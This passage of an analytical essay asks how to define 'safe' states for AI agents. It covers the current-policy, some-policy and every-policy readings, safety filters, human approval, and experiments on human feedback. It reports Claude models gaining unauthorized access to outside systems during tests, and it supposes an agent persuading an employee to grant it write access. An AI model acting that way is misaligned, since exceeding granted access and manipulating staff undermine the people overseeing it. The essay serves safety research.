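Neither of the other readings allows an action to leave the safe set in this way. If a state is safe on the current-policy reading, π never leads from it to harm. π then never leads to harm from the next state either, so that state is safe too. The current policy therefore can't leave its own safe set, so it can't commit a fault. On the every-policy reading, no action of any policy can leave the safe set, because a state already counts as unsafe if any action from it leads to a state where harm is possible. Only the some-policy reading lets a tester say that the policy made a safe situation unsafe. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a related approach to testing, in which a policy has a bug if another policy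 does better.

For the car, the definition places the fault 10 m from the obstacle, where continuing to brake gently makes it impossible to stop in time. Most people would also blame the 30 m of gentle braking before that, but the definition doesn't, because the car could still have stopped by braking hard at any point in that stretch. The definition identifies the point of no return. V* rises from −15 to 0 as the car approaches that point, so it better shows how the car got into trouble.

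Finding faults requires deciding whether states have a safe policy. One way is to work backwards from the failure states, which mirrors the ATL procedure, but on Schmalz and Jain's test problems this ran out of memory because the failure states alone were too numerous. Their algorithm, iPI, starts with a candidate policy, tries to prove it safe, and changes it only where it discovers an unsafe state. Its variants decided almost all cases within a second, on problems with up to 80 integer variables. So it can be quick to compute whether a state is safe under some policy, even in a huge state space, as long as somebody has written down what each action does.

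### Using one policy's safe set for another

The engineer who trusted the label on B applied a judgment about one agent to another. This can be legitimate, as So and colleagues prove, if a safety filter stands between the new policy and the system. The filter replaces any unacceptable action that the new policy proposes with the nearest acceptable one. An action is acceptable if it doesn't let V^π rise above zero, where π is the old policy.

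In X^π, the filter can always fall back on the old policy's action, because V^π never rises while the system follows π. V^π measures the worst harm still to come under π, and continuing to follow π can't make that worse. A system that starts in X^π therefore stays there, whatever action the new policy proposes. Theorem 2 of So and colleagues states that the safe set of the new policy with the filter contains the whole safe set of the old policy.

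Suppose a new driving policy never brakes. A filter that uses the gentle policy's V^π lets the car keep its speed of 20 m/s until the obstacle is 50 m away, after which the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more. The state at 60 m was labeled "safe" because the gentle policy avoids a crash from there. With the filter, that label is also true of the new policy, which would otherwise crash. On the server, the corresponding filter would block the delete command in B, but it does not guarantee safety from C, because C was never in the old agent's safe set.

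The filtered policy may be safe in more states than the old one. For this reason, So and colleagues use the filtered policy as the old policy in a new round of training. For two simulated drones that had to avoid a moving obstacle, two rounds brought the share of unsafe states close to zero. They also tested a filter on a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 16 state variables, using a new policy that steered the jet nose-first toward the ground. The filter's safe region was considerably larger than those of competing filters.

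The theorem requires a filter that runs all the time and can override the agent. The filter also needs an accurate model of how the system responds, and So and colleagues warn that errors in the model may make the filter unsafe. They also approximate V^π with a neural network, and say they can claim no guarantee unless someone verifies that the network meets the filter's conditions. No one has a model of a company's live server that is accurate enough to meet the theorem's requirements. Claude Code's filter makes harm less likely, but it doesn't make an old label hold for a new agent in the theorem's sense.

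### A person who stops unsafe runs

So and colleagues assume that a formula for h exists. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) instead get the information from a person in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. The person watches a robot repeatedly follow one policy and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The last state of each stopped run is an "error state". In later runs, a warning system raises an alarm whenever the robot comes too close to a known error state.

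Conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs very few assumptions about the data, sets how close a new state must be to a known error state to trigger the alarm. The method measures the distance from each of the N error states to its nearest neighbour among the others, then sorts these distances from smallest to largest. If the user accepts missing a fraction ε of unsafe runs, the alarm threshold is the distance at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 25 error states and ε = 0.2, this is the 21st smallest distance. If new error states come from the same source as the old ones, a new one is equally likely to fall at any rank, so it will be within the threshold at least 80% of the time.

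The guarantee is that, among runs of this policy that the person would have stopped, at most a fraction ε will pass without an alarm. This holds on average over the data sets that might have been collected, so the miss rate with a particular set of 25 error states can be somewhat higher or lower. In one simulation, a drone that didn't know where the obstacles were crashed in 52% of its demonstration runs. With ε = 0.2, the chance of a crash without warning was at most about 0.2 × 0.52, or 10%, and the drone had no collisions in 50 test runs with the warning system.

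False alarms have no such limit. Feldman and colleagues reduce them by also measuring the distance to known safe states, but a threshold that catches most unsafe runs may still stop many safe ones. The guarantee also requires runs to start in the same sort of states as the runs the person watched. Most importantly, it holds for only one policy, because the policy determines where the error states lie. A different policy may fail in states the first one never reached, and the alarm would not go off there.

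The person can also stop a run early, for example when a collision looks imminent, and the alarm then learns to sound about that early. What counts as imminent depends on the reading. An observer who predicts what the gentle car will do should stop the run at 40 m or before, while one who waits until no policy could avoid a collision will let the car get within 10 m. An alarm trained on the second observer's stops would sound too late for braking to prevent a collision, so the some-policy reading is a poor choice for labels meant to trigger an intervention.

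### When nobody can find or use the safe policy

The some-policy reading requires only that a safe policy exists. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, show that this may be of little use. In their example, an explorer can leave its starting point S for a place B. The way back leads through U in one of two equally likely worlds and through L in the other. The explorer can be certain that a return policy exists, but it doesn't know which world it is in, so it can't tell which way to take.

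The problem is the order of the quantifiers. In the example, every possible world has some policy that returns, but no single policy returns in all of them. The same problem can arise with the server. Suppose the migration in C left two snapshots, only one of them intact, and restoring the wrong one overwrites the other. Whichever snapshot is intact, some policy restores it, but an agent that can't tell them apart may restore the wrong one and destroy the data.

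Moldovan and Abbeel's remedy is to require a single return policy for all the worlds the explorer considers possible. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if some such return policy would get the explorer home with probability at least δ when someone recalls it at a random moment. If a wrong guess in the example leaves no way home, a return policy that picks one route succeeds half the time, so going to B is δ-safe only for δ up to about 0.5. Averaging the two worlds into one and planning in the average doesn't work as a shortcut, because in another of their examples a policy that is unsafe given the real uncertainty looks safe in the averaged model. Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check efficiently, which may rule out some safe policies.

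A safe policy can also be known and still be too complicated to carry out. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, in *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability*, give the example of a ticket machine. There may well be a sequence of choices that produces the right ticket, but if it is too complex for most customers, the machine is practically useless. Their logic NatATL replaces ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ with ⟨⟨G⟩⟩≤k, which means that the group has a suitable strategy of complexity at most k. A strategy is a list of rules, and its complexity is the total number of symbols in their conditions. One strategy for the ticket machine is:

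- if there is no ticket and nothing is selected, select one (5 symbols);
- if there is no ticket and something is selected, pay (4 symbols);
- otherwise do nothing (1 symbol).

Its complexity is 10. In the same way, ⟨⟨ai⟩⟩≤k□¬harm gives a stricter some-policy reading, on which a state is safe only if some policy of complexity at most k avoids harm from there. The smallest k that makes the formula true indicates how hard it is to avoid harm. For any fixed k, a computer can check the formula in polynomial time. If k is part of the input, the problem is NP-complete for formulas of this kind, so it can be harder than checking without a complexity limit.

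Jamroga and colleagues introduced the limit with people in mind and accept that arbitrary strategies make sense for a machine. For an AI system, the right k therefore depends on who would have to carry out the safe policy. If an on-call engineer has to take over the migration in C, a rollback with forty conditions hardly makes the state safe. The agent might handle forty conditions easily, but it would still have to find them.

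### Whether a state can be safe at all

Moldovan and Abbeel draw a more radical conclusion from another example. A safe policy and an unsafe policy both start with the same action in S and both pass through the same state B. The safe policy moves on from B in a way that keeps the risk at an acceptable level, while the unsafe one ends up, with certainty, in a state that it can never leave. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

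1. If a state were safe in itself, no policy that passed through it would be unsafe on that account, and if it were unsafe in itself, no safe policy could pass through it.
2. A safe policy and an unsafe policy both pass through B.
3. So B is neither safe nor unsafe in itself.
4. Safety should therefore be defined for policies and not for states.

They add that risk depends on how often a policy visits a state as well as on which states it visits. Suppose that crossing an icy bridge goes wrong 5% of the time and that a total risk of 20% is acceptable. Four crossings carry a risk of 18.5%, but five carry 22.6%. The bridge doesn't change between crossings, so a label on the bridge can't show how many crossings are acceptable.

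A good answer to the point about repeated visits is to add the remaining safety budget to the state, a method by Sootla and others that Yang and colleagues describe in their tutorial. "At the bridge with one crossing left" and "at the bridge with none left" are then different states and can have different labels. This also fits the idea of a state as a complete description, but raters then have more states to label and need to see the budget.

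The budget doesn't resolve the rest of the argument, because two policies can still do different things in the same state. The weak step here is the first one, which treats "safe in itself" as a single property, when a state can have several that depend on policies in different ways. Membership in X^π is definite once π is named, and membership in X* is definite without naming any policy. B can be in X* even though some policies fail after passing through it. Labels on states can therefore be well defined despite the argument if they come with a policy or a statement of which policies count.

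### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have long debated the closely related question of whether a person's obligations depend on what that person will do later or only on what they could do. According to Cohen and Timmerman's *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, the debate grew out of an argument that utilitarianism is incoherent. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter popularized its best-known example in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The professor is the best person for the job and has the time, but after accepting would keep putting the review off and never write it.

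PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* lists the features that define such cases. Applied to the professor, they are:

1. The professor can decline, accept and write the review, or accept and not write it.
2. Accepting and writing would be best, declining would be second best, and accepting without writing would be worst.
3. If the professor accepted, the review would not in fact get written.

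Both sides grant all of this but disagree about what the professor ought to do. Possibilists hold that people ought to do their part in the best course of action open to them. That course begins with accepting, so the professor ought to accept. Actualists instead compare what would happen after each choice. Accepting would lead to the worst result and declining to the second best, so the professor ought to decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) has a version in which someone is invited to an ex-partner's wedding and would get drunk and ruin it if they accepted.

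Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape a duty by pointing to their own bad habits. They say the professor could write the review, and "I wouldn't have done it anyway" is a poor excuse. Actualists reply that if the professor follows advice to accept, the editor gets no review. Cohen and Timmerman explain in *Actualism Has Control Issues* that actualists are committed only to the claim that facts about what a person would do can sometimes affect an obligation, while possibilists hold that they can't.

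The state after accepting resembles C in that a good way to continue is available but the agent won't take it. The state is safe on the some-policy reading because the professor could write the review, and unsafe on the current-policy reading because the professor won't. The two disputes have the same structure, although one is about what an agent ought to do and the other is about how to describe a state.

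Securitism takes a middle position and suggests a further reading of "safe". In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman describe a set of acts as securable for a person if the person could now form an intention that would lead them to carry out the whole set. Writing the review is securable if the professor could make a firm plan today and would then stick to it, but not if they would drift off whatever the plan. For the agent in C, the corresponding question is whether some instruction given now would make it roll back. An agent that would obey such an instruction is in a better position than one that would continue regardless, though C is safe for both on the some-policy reading.

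Another response is to accept two kinds of "ought". *Moral Obligations* defends such accounts, which its title calls "hybridist". One "ought" concerns the best that the person could do. The other, as Timmerman explains in a short introduction to the debate, is practical and takes the person's shortcomings into account, so it may recommend a lesser wrong now to prevent a greater one later. Ethicists haven't settled which view is correct, but a developer can still record both verdicts on C. Knowing that the agent could have rolled back helps the developer find the fault and repair the policy, while knowing that it will continue helps them decide whether to interrupt it.

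Even a possibilist has reason to prefer the current-policy reading when deciding whether to interrupt an agent. Possibilism sets aside predictions about a person's own later choices because those choices are up to that person, but other people can still use them. The editor can't write the review for the professor, and should ask someone else if they know it will never arrive. A developer deciding whether to leave the agent alone with the migration is in the same position as the editor.

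## Safe under every policy, and whose policies count

A developer who interrupts the migration in C relies on a prediction about one agent. The developer can no longer rely on that prediction once somebody updates the agent, replaces it with another model, or hides hostile instructions in a file it reads. A verdict under the every-policy reading still holds after these changes because it doesn't depend on the agent's habits, training or goals. To call A safe, a rater only needs to know that the account can't write to the database.

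If all physically possible behaviour counts, hardly any state in which an agent can do useful work is safe. Suppose a car has an obstacle on the road ahead. One available policy is to accelerate until the car hits it, so the car is unsafe at 40 m, 400 m and any other distance it has the fuel to cover. Only a car that can't move is safe. In the server example, B is unsafe because deletion is an available action. Even A is safe only because harm means data loss and the model contains nothing but the database. A real agent with read access might talk an employee into granting it write access.

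In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) call a system of people and AI safety-critical if the interaction could at some point violate a person's critical needs, so that the AI's decisions have to prevent this. On the every-policy reading, the safe states are those where the AI has nothing to prevent. Bajcsy and Fisac want an AI system to do more than avoid failures, and remark that if that were enough, "we could simply not turn it on".

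A judgment that a state is safe under every policy can also be wrong about the AI's surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests, after a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly offline simulation to the internet. Anyone who had judged those tests safe whatever the model did would have been wrong because the simulation was not isolated, even though that judgment assumed nothing about the model's behavior.

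### Which policies to count

A rater can judge a state's safety against one policy, every available policy, or some set in between. Let Π be the set of policies that count. A state is safe under Π if no policy in Π leads from it to harm, so the safe set is the intersection of the safe sets X^π for all policies π in Π. If Π contains only the current policy, this is the current-policy reading, and if it contains every available policy, it is the every-policy reading. Adding policies to Π can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it.

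One natural choice for Π is the set of policies within the system's abilities. Suppose the database software has a flaw that would let a skilled attacker turn read access into write access. A is then safe only if the agent could never find the flaw. The complexity limit k from the logic NatATL would make this precise if only policies with at most k symbols counted. The limit wouldn't rule out harm in B, because deleting a database takes little skill and a policy that does it can be very short.

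A more capable agent has more policies available, so more states count as safe if one safe policy is enough, but fewer do if every policy must be safe. Such an agent might know how to rescue the data in E and also how to break out of A.

Evaluators already rely on limits of this kind. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers wrote it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their verdict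 therefore depends more on what the models could do if they behaved badly than on how they behave now.

Such a verdict no longer applies once the models become more capable, and it is hard to tell when that has happened. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The results fitted the existing trend, but METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities from them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, the automation of AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

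Another choice for Π is the set of policies near the current one, which requires a measure of distance. One option is to limit how much more likely any action may become:

π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ≤ α for every state s and action a.

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) attribute this limit to an earlier method called SPoRt, and point out that its bound on the risk grows with the length of a run until it is too loose to be useful. Suppose the server agent deletes the data with a probability of one in a million at each step, and α is 10. An updated agent may then delete it with a probability of up to 1 in 100,000 per step. The risk of deletion is at most about 1% over 1,000 steps, but it can reach 63% over 100,000. If the old policy never deletes the data, no policy within the limit does either, since ten times zero is zero.

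A developer who wants a label to stay valid after further training might instead count every policy that the training could produce. This is the hardest of the three sets to describe, because it depends on the data, the reward and the length of the training. A reward for freeing disk space, for example, could turn a careful editor into an agent that deletes things. Some training methods are designed to keep safe states safe. Given their assumptions, the feasible policy iteration of Yang and colleagues never shrinks the current safe set, so a state that is safe under the current policy is also safe under every policy the method could later produce. For training without such a guarantee, the developer can restrict which policies the training can produce.

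### A certified region of policies

SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, is for agents controlled by a neural network. It draws a box around the network's current parameters, proves that every policy in the box is safe on the old task, and keeps all later training inside the box.

The method starts from a function U(s, a), which is 1 if action a in state s has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step, and 0 otherwise. A state is safety-critical if at least one action there has U = 1. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action has U = 0 in every safety-critical state.

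The most probable action is awkward to optimize because it can change abruptly when the parameters barely change. SafeAdapt therefore uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability exceeds M/(1 + M), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + M) and all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe. For example, if three of four actions are safe, their total probability has to exceed 0.75.

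SafeAdapt checks a whole box of networks at once by replacing each parameter with an interval and computing the range of possible outputs. It looks for the largest box in which the lowest possible total stays above the threshold. It then trains on the new task as usual, but after every update it moves any parameter that has left its interval back to the edge. Anisimov and colleagues contrast this hard limit with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common technique that only penalizes changes to important parameters, so a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

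Their theorem states that every policy in the box chooses a safe action in every safety-critical state of the old task. It needs four assumptions:

- there are finitely many states and actions;
- every safety-critical state has at least one safe action;
- the original policy already passes the threshold;
- the agent always takes its most probable action.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on small grid worlds. In one of them, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it and then has to learn a new arrangement of holes. All the methods solved the new 4×4 layout perfectly, but they differed on the old one:

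| Method | Safety-critical states in which the agent still chose safely | Trajectories without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 88% | 10% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

In a second environment, the agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones. After either ordinary training or EWC, it chose safely in only 93% of the safety-critical states, but all its trajectories were safe because it never reached the states where it would have chosen unsafely. A rater who watched only its runs would have missed several faults that a rater labeling every state would have found.

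The guarantee is narrower than "safe after any update" because it covers only the old task, not the new arrangement of holes. It doesn't ensure that the box contains a policy that does either task well, and on an 8×8 lake the agent did slightly worse on the new layout. The guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. In a state with three safe actions, a certified policy may still give nearly 25% probability to an unsafe one, which can cause harm if the agent samples its actions, as language models usually do.

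In the server example, SafeAdapt would certify nothing around the current policy, because that policy continues the migration in C. Suppose the developer first retrains the agent to roll back, treats D as the end of a run and leaves out E, where no action is safe. If the retrained policy passes the threshold, every policy in the box edits in B and rolls back in C. B and C are then safe for this agent and for every update that stays in the box, which is far more than one policy but not all policies. The approach is far from working on a large language model, because nobody can list the model's safety-critical states. The interval calculation also becomes looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the box.

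### An operator who can refuse

So far only the agent's policies have counted. Suppose a human operator must now approve each deletion in B. When the agent asks to delete, the server moves from B to a new state, R, where the request is pending. In R, the operator can approve the request, which leads to D, or refuse it, which leads back to B. The agent can't withdraw a request.

Whether B is safe now depends on whose policies count, and so on which player the ATL formula names. The commitment operator can also hold the human to a known habit:

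| Claim | Formula | True in B? | True in R? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator can prevent harm | ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩□¬harm | Yes | Yes |
| The AI can prevent harm | ⟨⟨ai⟩⟩□¬harm | Yes | No |
| No behaviour of either leads to harm | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬harm | No | No |
| No harm follows if the operator always refuses | C_operator(refuse, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬harm) | Yes | Yes |
| No harm follows if the operator always approves | C_operator(approve, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬harm) | No | No |

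The top row is true because the operator can refuse every request, whatever the agent does. The third row is false because the agent might ask and the operator might approve. "It's safe, a person has to sign off" could mean either of these, or that the person reliably refuses bad requests.

Alur and colleagues name the first two of these meanings. A condition is an "adversarial invariant" if it always holds whatever the other components do. It is a "collaborative invariant" with respect to one component if that component can't violate it alone, though the others may have to cooperate to preserve it. With the operator in place, the absence of data loss in B is a collaborative invariant with respect to the AI, but not an adversarial one.

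Alur and colleagues add that an invariant of the whole system has to pass the collaborative test for every component, but that passing all these tests isn't sufficient. For example, in B the agent can't delete the data alone because the operator can refuse, and the operator can't because the agent may never ask, but together they can delete it. A safety review that clears the agent and the approval process separately could miss this.

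The operator's power to refuse prevents harm only when the operator uses it. If an operator caught bad deletion requests at the 13.6% rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's auto mode test, independently each time, the chance of stopping three in a row would be about 0.25%. The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩□¬harm would still be true, because it concerns what the operator could do. A label meant to predict data loss is more informative if it assumes the operator will behave as observed.

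### The human-AI safety game

Bajcsy and Fisac treat the person in the opposite way, as someone whose behaviour the AI has to guard against. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot says to take a bowl, the child may pick a metal one and later put it in the microwave. The advice causes no immediate harm, but it makes later harm possible. The chatbot can prevent this by specifying a microwave-safe bowl.

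They define the safe set as

Ω* = the states from which some AI policy avoids failure against every allowed human policy.

This combines a some-policy reading for the AI with an every-policy reading for the human. Applied to the server with no limits on the human, it agrees with ⟨⟨ai⟩⟩□¬harm. B is in Ω* because the agent can avoid asking to delete, but R is not, because the operator might approve. The formula for the operator gives the opposite verdict on R, so a state with a request pending is safe if one trusts the operator to prevent harm but unsafe if one trusts only the AI.

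The word "allowed" limits which human actions count, just as Π limits which agent policies count. Designers choose which human actions the AI has to expect in each situation. They can include everything a person could physically do, or leave out reckless behaviour, such as taking a harmful action while aware of its consequences. If they leave it out, whether R is safe depends on what the agent's request contained. If the agent stated plainly that the deletion would destroy the only copy of the customer data, and the operator has understood this, approval would be reckless and no longer counts, so R is safe. If the agent mentioned only "cleaning up old tables", an operator might approve the request in good faith, so R remains unsafe.

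Any action that remains allowed counts in full, however unlikely. Bajcsy and Fisac emphasize that their imagined human is a worst case, not a statistical model of people. They also acknowledge that when engineers lack a good model of human behaviour, the most cautious assumptions often make automated systems overly conservative, even in ordinary interactions. They suggest using language models to generate plausible human responses, which could help set limits on the allowed actions. This might exclude absurd behaviour, but people could still respond in ways the language model fails to generate.

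Membership in Ω* means only that the AI could keep things safe. To ensure that it does, Bajcsy and Fisac add a safety filter much like that of So and colleagues, with a fallback policy designed only to avoid failure. If the filter's predictions are right and the initial state passes its check, their guarantee also covers every allowed human behaviour. The filter makes B safe whichever agent the company installs, because it blocks a request to delete before the server reaches R. When Bajcsy and Fisac wrote, these filters existed only for physical systems such as vehicles, and a filter for a chatbot would need a reliable model of how conversations affect people.

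### The kind master

Political philosophers disagree about a similar choice between what someone will do and what they could do. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit considers a slave whose master is kind. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A kind master may never interfere with what the slave does.
2. The master could still interfere at any time, at will and with impunity.
3. The slave therefore acts only with the master's permission, and has reason to watch the master's moods and stay in favour.
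4. Someone who lives by another's permission isn't free.
5. So freedom requires that nobody has such power over a person, and not merely that nobody uses it.

Pettit calls this kind of power "domination". The slave's situation resembles B, where the data survive because the agent happens to edit carefully. B counts as safe on the current-policy reading, but someone convinced by Pettit's argument may feel that a state should be called safe only if the data would survive a change in the agent's behaviour.

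The argument doesn't fully support the every-policy reading, though. Laws against assault leave it physically possible but remove impunity, so Pettit's test also excludes policies that somebody would effectively check or punish. The corresponding requirement for B would be a working control on deletion, such as an attentive operator, rather than the removal of write access.

Critics object that it is too strict to call people unfree whenever interference is merely possible, and that its probability should count. Matthew Kramer imagines a giant who could easily subjugate a whole community but wants only to live alone in a cave. Kramer sees no reason to call the neighbours unfree, since there is almost no chance that the giant will interfere. Thomas Simpson argues that a large enough group could always band together against any individual and overturn the laws that protect that person, so nobody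 can be free if the power to interfere is what matters. The every-policy reading has the same difficulty, since it counts almost no useful state as safe.

Pettit replies that if a low probability of interference were enough, slaves could make themselves free by flattering their masters. That conclusion seems wrong, because a master in a better mood still has the same power over them. The reply is convincing about freedom, which concerns a person's standing, but it applies poorly to a database. Customers want their records to survive and have no further complaint against a well-behaved agent because it could have deleted them, so the critics are right that probability should count for data loss.

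Their view suggests a label that gives each policy a weight, according to how likely it is to be the one in control. The risk in a state s is then

risk(s) = Σ P(π) · P(harm | s, π), summed over the policies π,

and the state is safe if the risk is at most some limit ε. If an update has a 1% chance of producing an agent that will delete the data, and the agent is otherwise harmless, the risk in B is 1%. With finitely many policies that each have some weight, setting ε to zero gives the every-policy verdict. A company might accept 1% for a test server with good backups but not for the only copy of its customers' records.

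The weights are hard to estimate in practice. A thousand independent sessions without a deletion are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a deletion rate of about 0.3% per session, and they are evidence only about the policy that ran in them. If the company will update the agent next month, there may be no trustworthy figure to put into the formula. In that case, even someone who thinks that only probability matters has reason to ask for safety under a wide range of policies.

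## Which reading people apply: the experiments

A rater who sees only the word "safe" decides which policies the label covers, whatever the developer intended. There is no direct test of which reading raters apply. The closest evidence comes from three studies, published between 2017 and 2022, in which people trained, supervised or compared simple simulated agents. Psychologists have also studied how outcomes affect judgments of decisions and risks.

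### The same step by different dogs

On the current-policy reading, the same state can get a different label once the labeler learns how the agent usually behaves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's feedback on an action also depends on the agent's usual behavior. Participants hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares.

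At the start, each participant learned that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares. Alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest route that avoided them.

After every step, the participant moved a slider that ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. MacGlashan and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing. There were three rounds of training. In the first two, the dog behaved as described, and in the third, every dog took the alright route. The first step of the third round was therefore the same move from the same square in all three groups, but the ratings differed:

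| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings for bad dogs differed significantly from those for alright and good dogs. The difference between alright and good dogs was small enough to be chance. Since the step was identical, the 28-point gap between bad and alright dogs must come from what participants knew about the dog.

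MacGlashan and colleagues explain the result with the advantage function,

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Here V^π(s) is the expected total reward from following policy π from state s, whereas in the car example V^π measured harm. Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a first and following π afterwards. If the route through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10, then switching to the detour has an advantage of 6 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and −4 for a good dog.

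This fits the praise for the bad dog, but it doesn't explain why participants punished the alright dog for doing what it always did. They may also have compared the step with the route they were trying to teach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), a follow-up, describes feedback as a comparison of recent behaviour with the trainer's desired policy.

The experiment shows that people take an agent's policy into account when they know it, but it concerns praise, which is a teaching tool. A trainer may praise a mediocre step to encourage a bad dog and punish the same step once the dog can do better, without changing their mind about how good the step is. The effect also runs in the opposite direction from the one the current-policy reading predicts for safety labels. A history of bad behaviour made ratings more positive, because the step was an improvement,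 whereas a history of deleting databases should make B look less safe. Participants had also heard what the dog was like and watched it for two rounds, while a rater may get one description of a server and nothing about the agent.

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the dog experiment. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe two competing assumptions about such feedback. The training method TAMER assumes that people rate an action as if the agent would go on to follow the policy they want to teach. COACH, the method of MacGlashan and colleagues, assumes that they rate it against the agent's current policy. In the server example, a rater who fits TAMER's assumption would find C acceptable if the policy they wanted to teach was to roll back.

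People may not all fit the same assumption. Zhang and colleagues report that some trainers mostly reward, others mostly punish, and some hardly respond at all. In one experiment they describe, instructions telling trainers that the agent would take their silence as approval or as disapproval changed what the silence meant. The wording of a labelling form could change the meaning of "safe" just as easily.

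### When supervisors step in

McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) studied judgments of danger directly in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*. They assume that a person supervising a robot has a mental model of how it moves, uses this model to work out the states from which the robot can still avoid a crash, and intervenes when the robot is about to leave those states. The states form a safe set on the some-policy reading, but this set depends on the supervisor's beliefs about the robot, which may be wrong.

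The simulated robots drove at a constant speed of 3 and could turn by at most 1 radian per unit of time, so their tightest turn had a radius of 3. A supervisor who believes that the limit is 0.75 expects a radius of 4, and will think that the robot has to start turning earlier. McPherson and colleagues estimated these beliefs from the points at which people intervened:

1. For each of several turning limits between 0 and 3, compute how much safety margin a robot with that limit would have in every state.
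2. Look up the margins at the points where the person intervened. Their average is the person's estimated threshold for stepping in.
3. Choose the turning limit for which the margins cluster most tightly around that average, in the sense that a normal distribution gives them the highest likelihood.

Twelve people aged 18 to 29 took part in the study, which reports results for 11. Participants were excluded if their estimated safe set contained states from which a real robot couldn't escape. Each participant first drove a robot for a minute to learn how it handled. They then watched robots drive towards an obstacle and decided where to intervene to avoid a crash.

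In the last phase, they supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles. A robot had an 80% chance of detecting an obstacle and steering around it. If it failed, the supervisor had to remove the obstacle before the robot hit it. The penalty for a crash was twice the penalty for a removal, and every removed obstacle reappeared somewhere else, so clearing the screen wasn't worthwhile. A removal counted as a false alarm if all nearby robots had already detected the obstacle.

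The teams differed in when they turned away from an obstacle they had detected. The standard team turned at the edge of the true safe set, while the learned team turned at the edge of the safe set estimated for that supervisor. The conservative team behaved as if each obstacle were twice its real size.

| Team | Earlier interventions inside the team's safe set | Predicted false alarms, relative to standard | Observed false alarms, relative to standard | False alarms per trial |
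|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 of 440 | 100% | 100% | 12.54 |
| Learned | 220 of 440 | 55.4% | 58.3% | 7.31 |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 29% | 37.3% | 4.68 |

The predictions assume that a supervisor who intervened inside a team's safe set would do so again before a robot from that team had started to turn. The predictions were fairly accurate. The learned and conservative teams both caused significantly fewer false alarms than the standard team, but didn't differ significantly from each other.

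About 90% of the earlier interventions came while the robot could still have avoided the obstacle. These supervisors may have underestimated how quickly the robot turned, wanted some room to spare, or predicted a crash. Every robot in that phase was heading for an obstacle, so someone who thought "it will crash" and someone who thought "it is about to lose its last escape" both had reason to step in. Someone who expected a crash from the start could also have waited, since avoiding the crash, which was the task, didn't require intervening early.

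The last phase did include robots that would steer away, but it doesn't settle the matter either. A robot that turns early shows sooner that it has seen the obstacle, so it causes fewer false alarms even if supervisors only want to predict what it will do. This would also explain why the conservative team, which wasn't fitted to the supervisors' beliefs, did at least as well as the learned one. McPherson and colleagues rely on this kind of prediction in their proof. If a robot crosses the edge of the supervisor's safe set without turning, the supervisor can infer that it hasn't detected the obstacle.

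The participants also differed. The safe sets estimated for three of them were close to the standard one, and those for another three were close to the conservative one. The other five seemed to prefer that robots begin a gradual turn well in advance. Eleven people are too few to show reliably how common each pattern is, but the differences make it doubtful that one boundary fits everybody.

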